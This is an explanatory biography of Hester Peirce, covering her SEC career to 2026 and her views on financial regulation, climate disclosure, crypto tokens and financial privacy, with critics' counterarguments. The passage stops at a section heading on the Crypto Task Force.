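# Hester Peirce: her career and her views on financial regulation, crypto and AI

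## Education, legal work and public posts

Hester M. Peirce is an American securities lawyer and a Republican. She was a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, from 11 January 2018 to 2 October 2026. She was already known as a critic of financial regulation, particularly the laws and rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, before she joined the commission and could vote on regulation herself. Democrats held the majority for nearly four of her years there, and Republicans ran the agency for her last twenty months.

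### How the SEC works

Securities are tradable investments, such as shares and bonds. The SEC oversees the companies that offer them to the public, the exchanges on which they trade, and mutual funds. It also oversees broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, and investment advisers, whom clients pay for advice and who must by law serve the client's interest. Many of its rules concern disclosure, the duty to give investors the information they need to judge for themselves. The agency does not decide whether an investment is good. In *SEC Commissioner Peirce Speaks at U.S. Chamber of Commerce Capital Markets Summit*, a June 2026 speech to the largest American business lobby, Peirce called that restraint wise. She added that it means markets will always contain products that some commissioners personally dislike.

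Five commissioners lead the agency when every seat is filled. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and the president picks one as chair, who directs the staff and largely decides what comes up for a vote. Terms last five years, and one ends each June. A commissioner whose term has ended may stay until a successor arrives, but not past the end of the next session of Congress. That allows up to about eighteen more months, according to Chief Investment Officer's *SEC Dwindles to 2 Commissioners This Week*, a trade-press report of October 2026.

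No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, but the president does not have to fill the remaining seats. President Donald Trump did not replace Jaime Lizárraga, a Democrat who left in January 2025, and had not replaced Caroline Crenshaw, the last Democrat, when Peirce resigned.

A new rule normally takes two votes. Staff in the division responsible for the subject draft a proposal, with an estimate of its costs and benefits, and the commissioners vote on whether to publish it. The public then commonly has thirty to sixty days to send written comments. The staff review the comments and revise the text, and the commissioners vote on whether to adopt it. A simple majority is enough. The agency has to publish its reasons and answer the significant objections. Anyone the rule harms can ask a federal appeals court to strike it down on the grounds that the agency went beyond the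 powers Congress gave it or reasoned badly.

The commission sometimes asks questions before it proposes anything. In April 2026, for example, it issued a "concept release" about the Consolidated Audit Trail, a very large system for monitoring trading. Repealing a rule follows the same process as adopting one, so when the commission wanted to drop its climate disclosure rules in June 2026, it first had to propose rescinding them.

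A commissioner who loses a vote can publish a dissent explaining the no vote. The dissent doesn't block the decision, but it may give opponents arguments to use in court and a later commission a basis for its own work. Commissioners also vote on whether to bring and settle enforcement cases. They must follow the statutes in all of these decisions. "I may have written the law differently if I were holding the pen," Peirce told the Chamber, but she said her job was to follow what Congress had written.

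### Law school, a clerkship and the SEC staff

Peirce earned a bachelor's degree in economics from Case Western Reserve University in 1993 and a law degree from Yale in 1997. She spent one college summer in Washington as a research assistant to scholars at the Smithsonian Institution. After Yale she returned to Washington and worked there for nearly thirty years.

Peirce's first post, in 1997–98, was as clerk to Judge Roger Andewelt of the US Court of Federal Claims, a trial court that mainly hears claims for money against the federal government. A clerk researches the law for a judge and helps to draft opinions. She credited Andewelt's advice and "ceaseless cheerleading" with getting her to the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering (now WilmerHale), where she was an associate (a junior lawyer) from 1998 to 2000.

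Peirce was a staff attorney in the SEC's Division of Investment Management from 2000 to 2004. The division oversees mutual funds, other investment companies and investment advisers. Its lawyers draft rules for those businesses and review the documents that funds give to investors. They also respond to firms that request exemptions or ask whether the staff would object to a plan. Peirce therefore had experience with rulemaking well before she began criticizing it publicly.

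From 2004 to 2008 she was counsel to Paul Atkins, a Republican commissioner. (Atkins was an ordinary member from 2002 to 2008 and became chair only in April 2025, although *Chief Investment Officer* describes him as chair when she worked for him.) A counsel is part of a commissioner's small personal staff. She reads the divisions' drafts, questions the people who wrote them, meets firms and other interested parties, advises the commissioner how to vote, and helps to write statements and speeches.

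### Two disputes from the Atkins years

In October 2004 the commission voted three to two to make most hedge fund managers register with it. Until then an adviser with fewer than fifteen clients could stay unregistered, and a hedge fund counted as one client no matter how many investors it had. The new rule counted the investors instead. Atkins and Cynthia Glassman, the two dissenters, argued that the majority had not shown why the rule was needed and had passed over less burdensome alternatives. In June 2006 a federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Goldstein v. SEC*, holding that an adviser's client is the fund and that the agency had no adequate justification for counting the fund's investors as clients.

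That ruling treated only the fund as the adviser's client, which left it unclear how far the law against defrauding clients protected the fund's investors. The commission responded in 2007 with Rule 206(4)-8, which forbids advisers to mislead investors in the funds they manage. Atkins supported the rule but published a concurrence objecting to the commission's position that an adviser could break it through carelessness, without intending to deceive.

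Peirce's public opinion on this second dispute dates from 2026. The statute prohibits conduct that is "fraudulent, deceptive, or manipulative", and its next sentence requires the SEC to define such conduct and prescribe ways to prevent it. Peirce argued that all three words describe a state of mind, so the prohibition covers only knowing or intentional misconduct. On her reading, the SEC's power to define fraud does not allow it to remove the requirement of intent. She thought the SEC could still write rules that penalise carelessness, or even blameless error, as long as the rules aim to prevent real fraud and do not define such conduct as fraud.

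The 2007 commission could reasonably answer this criticism by citing *SEC v. Steadman* (1992), in which a federal appeals court held that the SEC need not prove intent under this part of the statute. A negligence standard is also much easier to enforce, since investigators rarely find direct proof of what an adviser knew.

Peirce admitted in the same speech that as a commissioner she had supported enforcement cases based on negligence under the rule, and said she had since come to agree with Atkins. She had voted against his position on this point for years, so she did not bring all of her former employer's opinions to the commission. Her advice to him between 2004 and 2008 is not public, and his statements from that time are evidence only of his own thinking.

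### The Senate and the Mercatus Center

After leaving the SEC in 2008, Peirce joined the staff of the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Her SEC biography, *Hester M. Peirce*, gives her title as senior counsel. She advised Richard Shelby, then the committee's ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), and other members on securities issues.

Peirce was on the committee's staff when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The act was the largest rewriting of American financial law since the 1930s. The committee, chaired by the Democrat Christopher Dodd, produced the Senate's version. Minority staff analyse a bill, prepare amendments and take part in negotiations, but they do not control the text, and Shelby voted against the final act. The law also ended the fifteen-client exemption. This did by statute much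 of what the court in *Goldstein* had stopped the SEC from doing by rule, and it went against the position Atkins had defended in 2004.

The act contained more than ninety provisions that required the SEC to write rules, and Peirce's work for the committee came to include overseeing how regulators carried out the law.

From 2012 to 2017 she was a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. She directed its Financial Markets Working Group and published much of her criticism of Dodd-Frank there. She also taught at the university's law school as an adjunct professor. In 2015 President Barack Obama nominated her for a Republican seat on the SEC, but the full Senate never voted on her nomination.

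### Commissioner, 2018–2026

The White House announced on 18 July 2017 that Trump would nominate Peirce. The Senate confirmed her on 21 December, and she took office on 11 January 2018 to fill the remainder of a five-year term ending on 5 June 2020. Trump nominated her again, and on 6 August 2020 the Senate confirmed her for a full term ending on 5 June 2025. It did so by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. She and Crenshaw took their oaths on 17 August, which brought the commission to five members for the first time since 2018.

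What she could achieve depended on who held the other seats. While Gary Gensler, a Democrat, was chair, from April 2021 to January 2025, she could vote no and explain why. She dissented, for example, from a 2023 proposal about the use of predictive data analytics, including AI, by broker-dealers and investment advisers. After the presidency changed hands in January 2025, Mark Uyeda, a Republican commissioner serving as acting chair, put her in charge of a new Crypto Task Force. Atkins returned to the agency as its chair in April. After Crenshaw left in January 2026, the commission consisted of Atkins and two lawyers who had once been his counsel, Peirce and Uyeda.

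When Peirce left, Atkins and Uyeda (2026) described her as "often an army of one" in *Statement on Departure of Commissioner Hester Peirce* and wrote that she had set the agency's present course on digital assets. They have been her friends for two decades and share much of her outlook, so their tribute is good evidence of her standing among allies but weaker evidence of how much she, rather than the change of president, altered the agency's policy.

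### Departure and succession

Peirce's second term expired on 5 June 2025, but she stayed at the SEC for almost sixteen more months under the rule that lets commissioners serve past the end of their terms. On 19 May 2026, Regent University, a private Christian university in Virginia Beach, announced in *Regent Law Welcomes Gregory F. Jacob and Hester M. Peirce to Faculty* (2026) that she would join its law school as an associate professor in November. Two days later, Jarvis (2026) reported in *SEC's Peirce To Join Law School Faculty After Agency Exit* that she had not yet set a date for leaving the SEC.

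In her June speech, Peirce said she was sad to leave the work but "delighted" to give up the seat, because one person should not occupy it for too many years. She had held it for more than eight. Admirers in the crypto industry call her "Crypto Mom". In her *Exit Interview* with the legal news service Law360, she did not object to the name but warned investors that "the government is never your mom."

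Peirce's resignation letter to Trump is dated 21 September 2026, and she made it public on 25 September. In it she called her time as a commissioner "the honor of my professional lifetime". *SEC Commissioner Peirce to leave agency* (Volkova, 2026) reported on 25 September that she would leave on 2 October.

Her exit left Atkins and Uyeda, who belong to the same party, as the only members. A 1995 rule allows the SEC to do business with fewer than three commissioners, so the two can adopt or repeal rules with no one from the other party present to dissent. *Chief Investment Officer* reported that after Peirce confirmed she was leaving, the agency amended its quorum rule to make clear that if one of the two withdraws from a matter, the other can decide it alone.

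On 12 November Trump nominated Steven Levine to Peirce's empty SEC seat and Kristin Johnson to Crenshaw's, according to EconoTimes' *White House Sends Four Nominees for CFTC and SEC Seats to Senate* (2026). Levine was most recently general counsel and senior adviser at the White House Council of Economic Advisers and had earlier worked at the SEC. Johnson is a former Democratic commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives. Trump also nominated two people to the CFTC that day, and the four nominees included the first Democrats he had chosen for either regulator in his second term, according to Almazora's *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC's empty commission seats* (2026). Levine's term would end on 5 June 2030. The five-year term began when Peirce's expired, and she stayed on for months afterwards, so he would serve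 about three and a half years of it.

The Senate Banking Committee, where Peirce once worked, took up the nominations quickly. Its *Hearings* page lists a nomination hearing on 19 November, and the committee approved both SEC nominees by 24 votes to 0 on 1 December. The full Senate had not yet voted when EconoTimes' *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote* (2026) appeared the next day. If it does not vote before the new Congress convenes in January, the nominations would generally go back to the White House, and Trump would have to resubmit them.

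No news report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm that Peirce has started at Regent. Some online biographies still describe her as a sitting commissioner, though she left that post on 2 October.

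## The case for lighter financial regulation and its critics

Peirce developed her general view of regulation at the Mercatus Center, which raises its money from private donors. Its largest donors have included foundations tied to the industrialist Charles Koch, who has sat on the center's board.

Her biggest project there was *Dodd-Frank: What It Does and Why It's Flawed* (Peirce and Broughel, 2012), a book that goes through the Dodd-Frank Act title by title. Peirce wrote the chapters on fifteen of the sixteen titles. With Benjamin Klutsey, she later edited *Reframing Financial Regulation* (2016), a collection of seventeen chapters on what might replace the current system. Her most concise statement of the argument is the policy paper *Revisiting Dodd-Frank* (2017), published five months before Trump chose her for the SEC.

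### The argument

Peirce built on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that prices convey it. Peirce and Klutsey (2016) applied this to finance in *Market-Based Financial Regulation*, the introduction to their collection. They argued that even an able regulator cannot work out what interest rate a lender should charge or which investments belong in a given person's portfolio, and that customers settle such questions by buying or refusing to buy, which leads firms to adjust.

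In the 2017 paper she also argued that shareholders, creditors and customers have reason to watch a firm because they lose money when it goes wrong, but that they stop watching when the government promises to do it for them. She gave the example of deposit insurance, asking "how often do you check your bank's balance sheet?" She also thought a regulator's mistake was harder to contain than a bank's. A bank that misjudges a risk mostly hurts itself, but if every bank follows the same mistaken instruction, they all get into trouble together.

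Peirce argues that regulation helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. In her account, capital rules treated mortgage-backed securities as safer than the mortgages themselves, which gave banks a reason to buy the securities. Other rules made firms rely on a few officially recognised credit rating agencies, and federal policy steered money into housing. In *The Dodd-Frank Act and Regulatory Overreach* (2015), her testimony to a House subcommittee, she called the usual story of market failure inaccurate. She said Congress had responded by giving more power to regulators who do not always get things right.

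Under Dodd-Frank, large banks have to run stress tests (estimates of how they would fare in a severe downturn) and write plans for their own orderly failure. Peirce considered both exercises useful, but she feared that such detailed rules would lead staff to work on the regulator's questions at the expense of their own. Regulators standardise so that they can compare answers across firms, and they may therefore miss a danger peculiar to one firm. Peirce and Broughel argue that customers lose too, because officials who steer people toward "safer" products leave them with fewer choices and higher prices.

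Regulation burdens small firms most, because much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. Every mortgage lender has to change its forms when the disclosure rules change, but a large lender can spread the legal fees over many more loans. JPMorgan had more than 5,000 compliance staff at the time, while a small bank might have had five. Small banks also lend to farmers, seasonal workers and the self-employed because they know them personally, and standardised loans leave little room for that. Peirce therefore expected a law aimed at big banks to help those banks compete against smaller ones.

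Peirce wanted any new rule to address an identified problem and to rest on an economic analysis of its effects. She thought much of Dodd-Frank failed that test. It required hedge fund advisers to register, limited debit card fees and made companies report their use of certain minerals from conflict zones, though in her view none of these matters had caused the crisis. It left alone Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies she considered central to the housing collapse. In a March 2014 comment listed on the Mercatus Center's *Hester Peirce* page, she objected that a banking regulator had released its economic analysis of the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, about three months after the rule was final.

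Peirce mainly wanted to reduce the discretion of officials. She did not want to return to the rules of 2007, which she called broken, and would have kept clear ground rules, market monitoring and the punishment of fraud. She also favoured simpler and higher capital requirements, a fairly strict rule under which shareholders' money absorbs more of a bank's losses. But she would have cut the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance substantially, made registration optional for hedge fund advisers and let more people invest in private securities.

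Little of this work dealt with financial technology. The 2016 collection has chapters by others on Bitcoin, algorithmic trading and online finance, but Peirce's own chapter, written with Vera Soliman, covers derivatives clearinghouses. She did write in favour of crowdfunding in 2014, and in her 2017 paper she called for regulation that "presumptively fosters innovation", a phrase that anticipates her later work on crypto.

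### The survey of small banks

Peirce, Robinson and Stratmann (2014) surveyed banks with less than $10 billion in assets for *How Are Small Banks Faring Under Dodd-Frank?*, to find out what the law was costing them. The online survey ran from July to September 2013 and had ninety-six questions on staffing, spending, products, mortgages, profits and merger plans. Some banking associations passed the link to their members, and the researchers sent it to more than 500 addresses. One bank declined to take part, saying it was "too busy working on Dodd-Frank".

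The opening section received at least partial answers from 222 banks in 41 states, and 162 banks reached the last section. The country had 6,279 banks of that size, so the 222 were about 3.5 percent of them. The researchers could not calculate a meaningful response rate because they did not know how many banks had received the link.

The median bank had one compliance employee before the Dodd-Frank Act and two afterwards, out of a staff of about fifty. About 83 percent of banks reported that their annual compliance costs had risen by more than 5 percent. About 81 percent found the act more burdensome than the Bank Secrecy Act, an anti-money-laundering law that bankers widely consider burdensome. About 37 percent had hired staff because of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new agency that writes rules for consumer loans. Nearly 6 percent had stopped offering home mortgages because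 of Dodd-Frank, and about 10 percent expected to stop.

Other answers were less negative. More than a third of the banks reported a higher return on equity since 2010, though nearly half reported a lower one. Slightly more banks had lowered customer fees than had raised them, and 91 percent had made no changes in anticipation of the Volcker Rule.

Peirce and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was not random and that banks recruited through trade associations might care more about regulation than others. Only four of the 190 banks that reached the relevant section reported no advocacy on regulation since the act. The 5 percent threshold was also low, because US consumer prices rose by about 7 percent between July 2010 and July 2013. A bank whose compliance spending only kept up with inflation would have been in the top category.

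A self-selected survey like this can show which rules bankers find troublesome and how they say they are responding. It cannot give the average cost for all small banks or separate the effect of Dodd-Frank from that of low interest rates. It also cannot show whether borrowers ended up with safer loans, because only banks answered.

Stronger evidence on lending came in 2018, when the economists Michael Bordo and John Duca published a working paper, *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Small Business*. They found that after 2010, small loans' share of business lending fell by 9 percentage points at larger banks and by about twice as much at small ones. After accounting for the business cycle and bank size, they still attributed much of the decline to the act.

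The disappearance of small banks is weaker evidence against the law. Marcus Stanley of Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that supports stricter rules, told the House Small Business Committee in 2016 that the number of community banks had fallen every year since 1984. Peirce herself cited other causes in testimony published by the Mercatus Center in 2013, including shrinking rural populations, costly technology and low interest rates.

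### The critics' case

Defenders of Dodd-Frank also begin from 2008, when the people who, on Peirce's theory, had the best information and the most to lose badly misjudged the risks. Banks bought protection on mortgage securities from the insurer American International Group without making sure that it could pay, in a market that Congress had left almost unregulated in 2000. Investors in those securities received long disclosure documents but relied on credit ratings. Peirce could reply that regulation had made the ratings influential, but no regulator required Lehman Brothers' lenders to finance a firm with debts about thirty times its capital.

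The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed both weak regulation and reckless management, and concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. In her 2015 testimony, Peirce drew on the dissent of one Republican member, Peter Wallison, who mainly blamed government housing policy. The three other Republicans published a separate dissent that named ten causes, both private and public. Peirce's claim that regulation played a part is easy to support, unlike her dismissal of market failure.

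Hayek's argument is also incomplete for banks, because the price of a loan reflects its value to the borrower and the lender but not the harm that a bank's collapse does to people who never dealt with it. In 2008 those people included millions who lost their jobs, and poorer households had the least savings to fall back on. Market discipline takes effect after a firm's bets go wrong, which may be too late to protect other people.

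Any attempt to weigh costs against benefits has the same problem. Banks can record what they pay compliance officers, but nobody can record the losses avoided when a crisis doesn't happen. David Min told the House Financial Services Committee in 2012 that cost-benefit analysis was a flawed tool for judging financial rules. The possible benefits are very large. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2013 that the 2008 financial crisis might have cost the country more than $10 trillion in lost output. At that cost, a law that cut the yearly chance of such a crisis by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $10 billion a year. Peirce believed that Dodd-Frank made a crisis more likely. If it raised the yearly chance by the same amount, it would cost the country about $10 billion a year. Crises are too rare for either side to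 prove its case from past data.

Supporters also deny that Congress ignored small banks. Senator Dodd called it a "myth" that the law hurt them, and small banks received exemptions from stress tests, from the limits on debit card fees and from direct supervision by the consumer bureau. Some of the survey's respondents found the exemptions less useful than they sounded, because bigger competitors' prices affected them anyway and examiners tended to expect small banks to meet the requirements for large ones.

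Both sides could cite the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. It was one of the mid-sized banks for which Congress had loosened the rules in 2018. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the lighter requirements, but also supervisors who had noticed problems and acted too slowly. The government protected all of the bank's depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit, much as Peirce had predicted it would in the next crisis.

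### The first nomination, 2015–16

Obama nominated Peirce in October 2015 together with Lisa Fairfax, a law professor and Democrat. At their joint hearing on 15 March 2016, Peirce agreed that it was "tremendously important" to review old rules to see whether they worked, according to a summary by SIFMA, a securities industry group (*Senate Banking Hearing on SEC Nominations*, 2016). She suggested starting with the rules on how stock markets are organised.

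The Democrats were more interested in political spending. In *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court had struck down limits on corporate election spending, and Senator Charles Schumer wanted the SEC to make companies disclose what they spent. Neither nominee would commit to such a rule. Schumer asked for written answers, which he called "frankly gobbledygook; maybe yes, maybe no", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Senate Banking Postpones Vote on SEC Commissioners as Democrats Demur* (2016). International Business Times noted that a budget law passed at the end of 2015 had blocked the SEC from making the rule, so a commitment would have had little immediate effect.

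Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a separate objection at the hearing, where she doubted that someone with Peirce's academic record could be a market watchdog, according to the *Senate Banking Committee Hearing Overview* (2016). In April, Warren said she had "serious concerns" about Peirce's views on Dodd-Frank, CU Times (2016) reported.

By then Shelby, Peirce's former boss, chaired the committee. On 7 April he called a vote on a group of nominees that included both women. Schumer, Warren, Robert Menendez and Jeff Merkley opposed the pair, some Republicans opposed Fairfax, and Shelby postponed the vote.

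The committee approved the nominees as a group on 19 May. ABA Banking Journal's *Senate Panel Advances SEC, Treasury, FDIC Nominees* (2016) listed six senators against, three from each party, and neither Schumer nor Merkley was among them. The six votes are a poor measure of opposition to Peirce because, as The Bond Buyer reported, the committee did not vote on each nominee separately. One of the six, the Republican Tim Scott, had objected to Fairfax in April, according to EY (2016).

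The Republican leadership never brought either nomination to the Senate floor. Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, called it "disgraceful" that the Senate had confirmed none of the twenty nominees the committee had received, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate panel advances nominees for SEC*. Both nominations lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2017. Peirce lost some Democratic support because of her work on Dodd-Frank, but the objection that held up the committee applied equally to the Democratic nominee.

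### The climate disclosure rule

As a commissioner, Peirce took a much firmer position on a similar disclosure question. On 6 March 2024 the SEC voted three to two to make public companies report on climate-related risks. Peirce and Uyeda dissented, the law firm Cooley (2024) reported. Peirce called her dissent "Green Regs and Spam" and objected to the rule's "insistence that climate issues deserve special treatment" (quoted in Ballotpedia, *SEC approves climate reporting rules (2024)*, 2024).

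Peirce based her argument on materiality. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding how to invest or vote. In *Change* (2024), a speech at the SEC the next day, she reasoned that all reasonable investors care about financial returns but disagree about everything else, so only returns can set a limit on what companies must disclose. She said that climate information may be material for a particular company, but that the rule treated a long, detailed list of it as material for every company. This repeated her Mercatus argument that central officials were guessing what investors needed and that companies would pay to produce it.

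Companies faced substantial costs under the rule. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2024), a free-market advocacy group that opposed it, cited SEC estimates of $327,000 per firm in the first year and $628 million overall.

In *Statement by Chair Gensler on Final Rules Regarding Mandatory Climate Risk Disclosures*, Gensler (2024) defended the rule by Peirce's own standard, its value to investors. He argued that investors would get consistent and comparable information and that companies would know what to report. A flood or a carbon tax can reduce profits like any other risk, and investors cannot easily compare companies that each describe these risks in their own way.

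The final text also met part of her objection. According to A&O Shearman's *SEC adopts climate-related disclosure regime* (2024), only larger companies had to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they bought, and only where those emissions were material. The commission had dropped a proposal to cover the emissions of suppliers and customers. Peirce's objection was stronger for the notes to the accounts, where companies had to itemise severe-weather losses above a fixed percentage of income, whether or not those losses mattered to investors.

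The SEC's climate disclosure rule never took effect. The commission suspended it in April 2024 while opponents challenged it in court, stopped defending it in March 2025, and proposed to rescind it in late May 2026. Peirce supported the proposal in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on Proposed Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Going beyond materiality, she argued that advocates wanted to use disclosure to change what companies make and how they make it, and that Congress had never given the SEC that power. The May vote was only on the proposal, although Global Relay's *Peirce out* described the rule as already rescinded.

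## Crypto and financial technology

Peirce wrote little about crypto at Mercatus but became known for her views on it at the SEC. She arrived in January 2018, just after a boom in which start-ups had raised billions of dollars by selling crypto assets to the public. These are digital tokens recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The commission had to work out whether rules written for shares and bonds covered these tokens. Peirce thought regulators should leave room for experiment, which the new industry was asking for.

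### When a token is a security

A company that sells securities to the public must register the sale with the SEC and publish detailed disclosures, unless it qualifies for an exemption. Exchanges and brokers that handle securities must register too. The law's list of securities includes "investment contracts", a term the Supreme Court defined in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). The company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to people from out of state, and offered contracts to grow and sell the fruit for them. The Court considered the land sales and the service contracts together and ruled that they were investment contracts. Under the Howey test, an investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

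Suppose a start-up wants to build a network on which people rent out spare disk space. It sells ten million tokens at $1 each, says buyers will eventually be able to use them to pay for storage, and promises to spend the proceeds on programmers. Someone who buys $1,000 worth has invested money. There is a common enterprise because the start-up pools the buyers' money and all the tokens rise or fall together. The buyer hopes to resell at a profit, which depends on the programmers' work. The sale therefore meets every part of the Howey test. Five years later, the start-up has closed and thousands of unrelated people run the network. If somebody then buys $20 of the same tokens to store photographs, that purchase almost certainly fails the test.

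The difficult cases lie between these two. People who buy on an exchange usually can't tell whether their money goes to the start-up or to another trader. In July 2023 two judges in the same Manhattan court disagreed about such purchases. Analisa Torres held that the company Ripple's direct sales to institutions were investment contracts but its sales on exchanges were not. Less than three weeks later, Jed Rakoff rejected that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs.

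Peirce's position starts from the view that a token, like the orange groves in SEC v. Howey, can be the subject of an investment contract without being a security itself. She wanted the SEC to explain how a token stops being subject to that contract.

### The 2018 dissent

Her first well-known intervention concerned the Winklevoss Bitcoin Trust, which planned to hold bitcoin and list its shares on a stock exchange, Bats BZX, so that investors could follow the price through a normal brokerage account. On 26 July 2018 the commission rejected the listing by three votes to one, according to Dechert's *SEC Again Rejects Winklevoss Proposal for Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Product* (2018). The majority, which included Jay Clayton, the chair Trump had appointed, held that BZX had not met the legal requirement that an exchange's rules be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation. Much bitcoin trading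 took place on unregulated platforms, and BZX had no agreement to share surveillance data with a large regulated bitcoin market.

In *Dissent of Commissioner Hester M. Peirce to Release No. 34-83723*, Peirce (2018) argued that BZX did satisfy the statute. She thought the SEC should have asked whether the exchange could police trading in the trust's shares, but had judged bitcoin itself instead. According to Mondaq's (2018) summary, she also thought the refusal made the problem worse by keeping out institutions that would make bitcoin markets more orderly. The dissent earned her the nickname "Crypto Mom".

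Peirce repeated this complaint for years. In a June 2022 speech, she accused the commission of having "many subtle ways of exercising merit regulation", her term for judging the quality of investments. She noted that as late as May 2021, SEC staff were telling some funds to consult them before filing plans to invest in bitcoin futures.

In August 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for another applicant, Grayscale, and in January 2024 the SEC approved a group of bitcoin products, with Gensler joining the two Republicans. The outcome matched Peirce's conclusion, but the court did not adopt her reasoning. It objected that the SEC had approved funds holding bitcoin futures and could not explain why it treated bitcoin itself differently. No such funds existed in the United States when Peirce dissented in 2018. Bitcoin's price doesn't settle whether her dissent was right either. It was about $8,000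 when she dissented, had fallen by more than half by December, and stood just under $75,000 in September 2026.

### The safe harbor

In a speech called "Running on Empty" on 6 February 2020, Peirce proposed a solution to what she called a "regulatory Catch 22". A network cannot become independent of its founders until many people hold and use its tokens. But the founders cannot distribute the tokens freely while the tokens may be subject to securities law, which may apply because the network still depends on the founders. JD Supra's *Proposed SEC Rule 195* reproduces this part of the speech.

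She proposed a three-year grace period in which developers could distribute tokens without registering them, according to Farrell Fritz's *Proposed Three-Year Digital Token Safe Harbor May Bridge Gap to Decentralization* (2020). Developers would have to make good-faith efforts to finish the network in that time, and any tokens they sold would have to be meant to help people use it. They would also have to publish the source code, the rules for creating tokens, the development plan, and the names and token holdings of the founding team. Laws against fraud would still apply. After three years the tokens would not be subject to securities law if the network was either decentralised, so that no person or group controlled it, or functional, so that holders could use the tokens for their intended purpose.

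In *SEC Commissioner Peirce Offers Proposal to Fill Gap Between Regulation and Decentralization*, a reprint of the speech, Peirce described her views as "not fully formed" and asked for criticism. Crowdfund Insider asked whether a team that missed the deadline would have to refund investors. It also objected that the second route treated any useful token as exempt, a mistake many token sellers had already made. A columnist in The Block's *The SEC meets decentralization theater with safe harbors for token sales* wondered why this one technology needed its own place in securities law.

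*Token Safe Harbor Proposal 2.0*, which Peirce released in April 2021, partly addressed this. It would require developers to update their plans every six months and provide a block explorer, a tool for looking up transactions on the ledger. When the safe harbor ended, they would file an exit report containing either an outside lawyer's analysis of why the network qualified or an announcement that they would register the tokens. The revision clarified what developers had to do at the end, but they would choose and pay the lawyer themselves. It also did little for buyers whose project failed.

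In *Digital Tulips?* (2018), the economists Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky studied about 4,000 planned and completed token sales and found that, judging by Twitter activity, fewer than half the start-ups were still alive four months after their sale. Early buyers also earned very high returns on average, so the data could support either letting investors decide whether to buy tokens or protecting them from the risk. The commission never voted on either version of the safe harbor.

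### LBRY and Coinbase

Under Gensler the SEC sued many crypto firms. Peirce called this regulation by enforcement, meaning that the agency made policy through lawsuits instead of published rules. She illustrated it with the case against LBRY, a New Hampshire company whose network let people publish videos and other files. The SEC sued LBRY in 2021 over unregistered token sales worth about $11 million, without alleging fraud, and won in November 2022. It first sought $22 million, but the final penalty was about $112,000, and by then LBRY was shutting down.

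In October 2023, after the litigation ended, Peirce published her reasons for opposing the case. She wrote that LBRY had a working network with real users, and that the SEC could have spent the same effort on rules that such a company could follow. LBRY is a sympathetic example, but it does little to support her claim that the law was unclear. The judge held that LBRY had led buyers to expect profits from its work, that a token can be useful and still be sold as an investment, and that the company had fair notice of the law.

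In July 2022, the exchange Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write rules for crypto. The commission sued Coinbase in June 2023 for operating an unregistered exchange and denied the petition that December by three votes to two. Peirce and Uyeda dissented, arguing that the petition raised real questions and that the SEC should at least have begun collecting views on them.

In March 2024 a judge let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase proceed, finding that the disputed transactions fell comfortably within the Howey test. In January 2025 an appeals court held that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal to write rules for crypto, but declined to order it to write any. Judging by the rulings, the Howey test was clear enough for a start-up selling tokens to fund its own work, but much less clear for resales on exchanges, as the split between Judges Torres and Rakoff showed. No court had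 worked out how an exchange could comply with rules built around brokers, clearinghouses and paper-era custody.

### Financial privacy

Peirce objects to the bulk collection of financial data in ordinary stock markets as well as in crypto. The commission ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes and investigators needed months to reconstruct the trading. The system records every order, order change and trade in US shares and options, and its original design linked each one to a customer. In a 2020 dissent, Peirce objected that the government would be watching millions of people who were not suspected of any wrongdoing.

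Peirce also thinks the audit trail isn't worth what it costs. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, published with the April 2026 concept release, she wrote that the system's expected annual budget was $55 million in 2016, but its actual budget was almost $250 million until recently. By then the commission had cut some of the costs and stopped requiring firms to submit customers' personal details. She still called the audit trail "a massive market surveillance monitoring operation" in farewell remarks reported by The Defiant, a crypto news site, and criticised the government's "haystacks" of data in a September 2026 speech.

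Peirce objects more broadly to the third-party doctrine, under which people lose most of their constitutional protection for records they give to a bank or another company. At a December 2025 SEC roundtable, she said that a person's finances can reveal more about their inner life than a search of their house, according to GRIP's *Sixth SEC crypto roundtable addresses surveillance and privacy tech*. The SEC cannot change the doctrine, which comes from the Supreme Court, but it can decide how much data to demand and encourage technology that proves a fact about a customer without exposing their other information. Peirce (2026) discusses this technology in *Privacy And PetShops*, a speech at Georgetown.

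Blockworks' *A regulator's radical defense of privacy* quotes Peirce as saying that people must be free to use privacy tools "even though doing so enables people to use them for bad purposes." Such misuse can be extensive. In 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the path of crypto payments, and estimated that more than $7 billion had been laundered through it, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The audit trail's defenders can also point out that manipulators spread their trades across many brokers and exchanges, so investigators with only one firm's records may see nothing odd. Neither side has published a good estimate of how many cases the audit trail has made possible, which would be the most useful number in this dispute.

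### The Crypto Task Force

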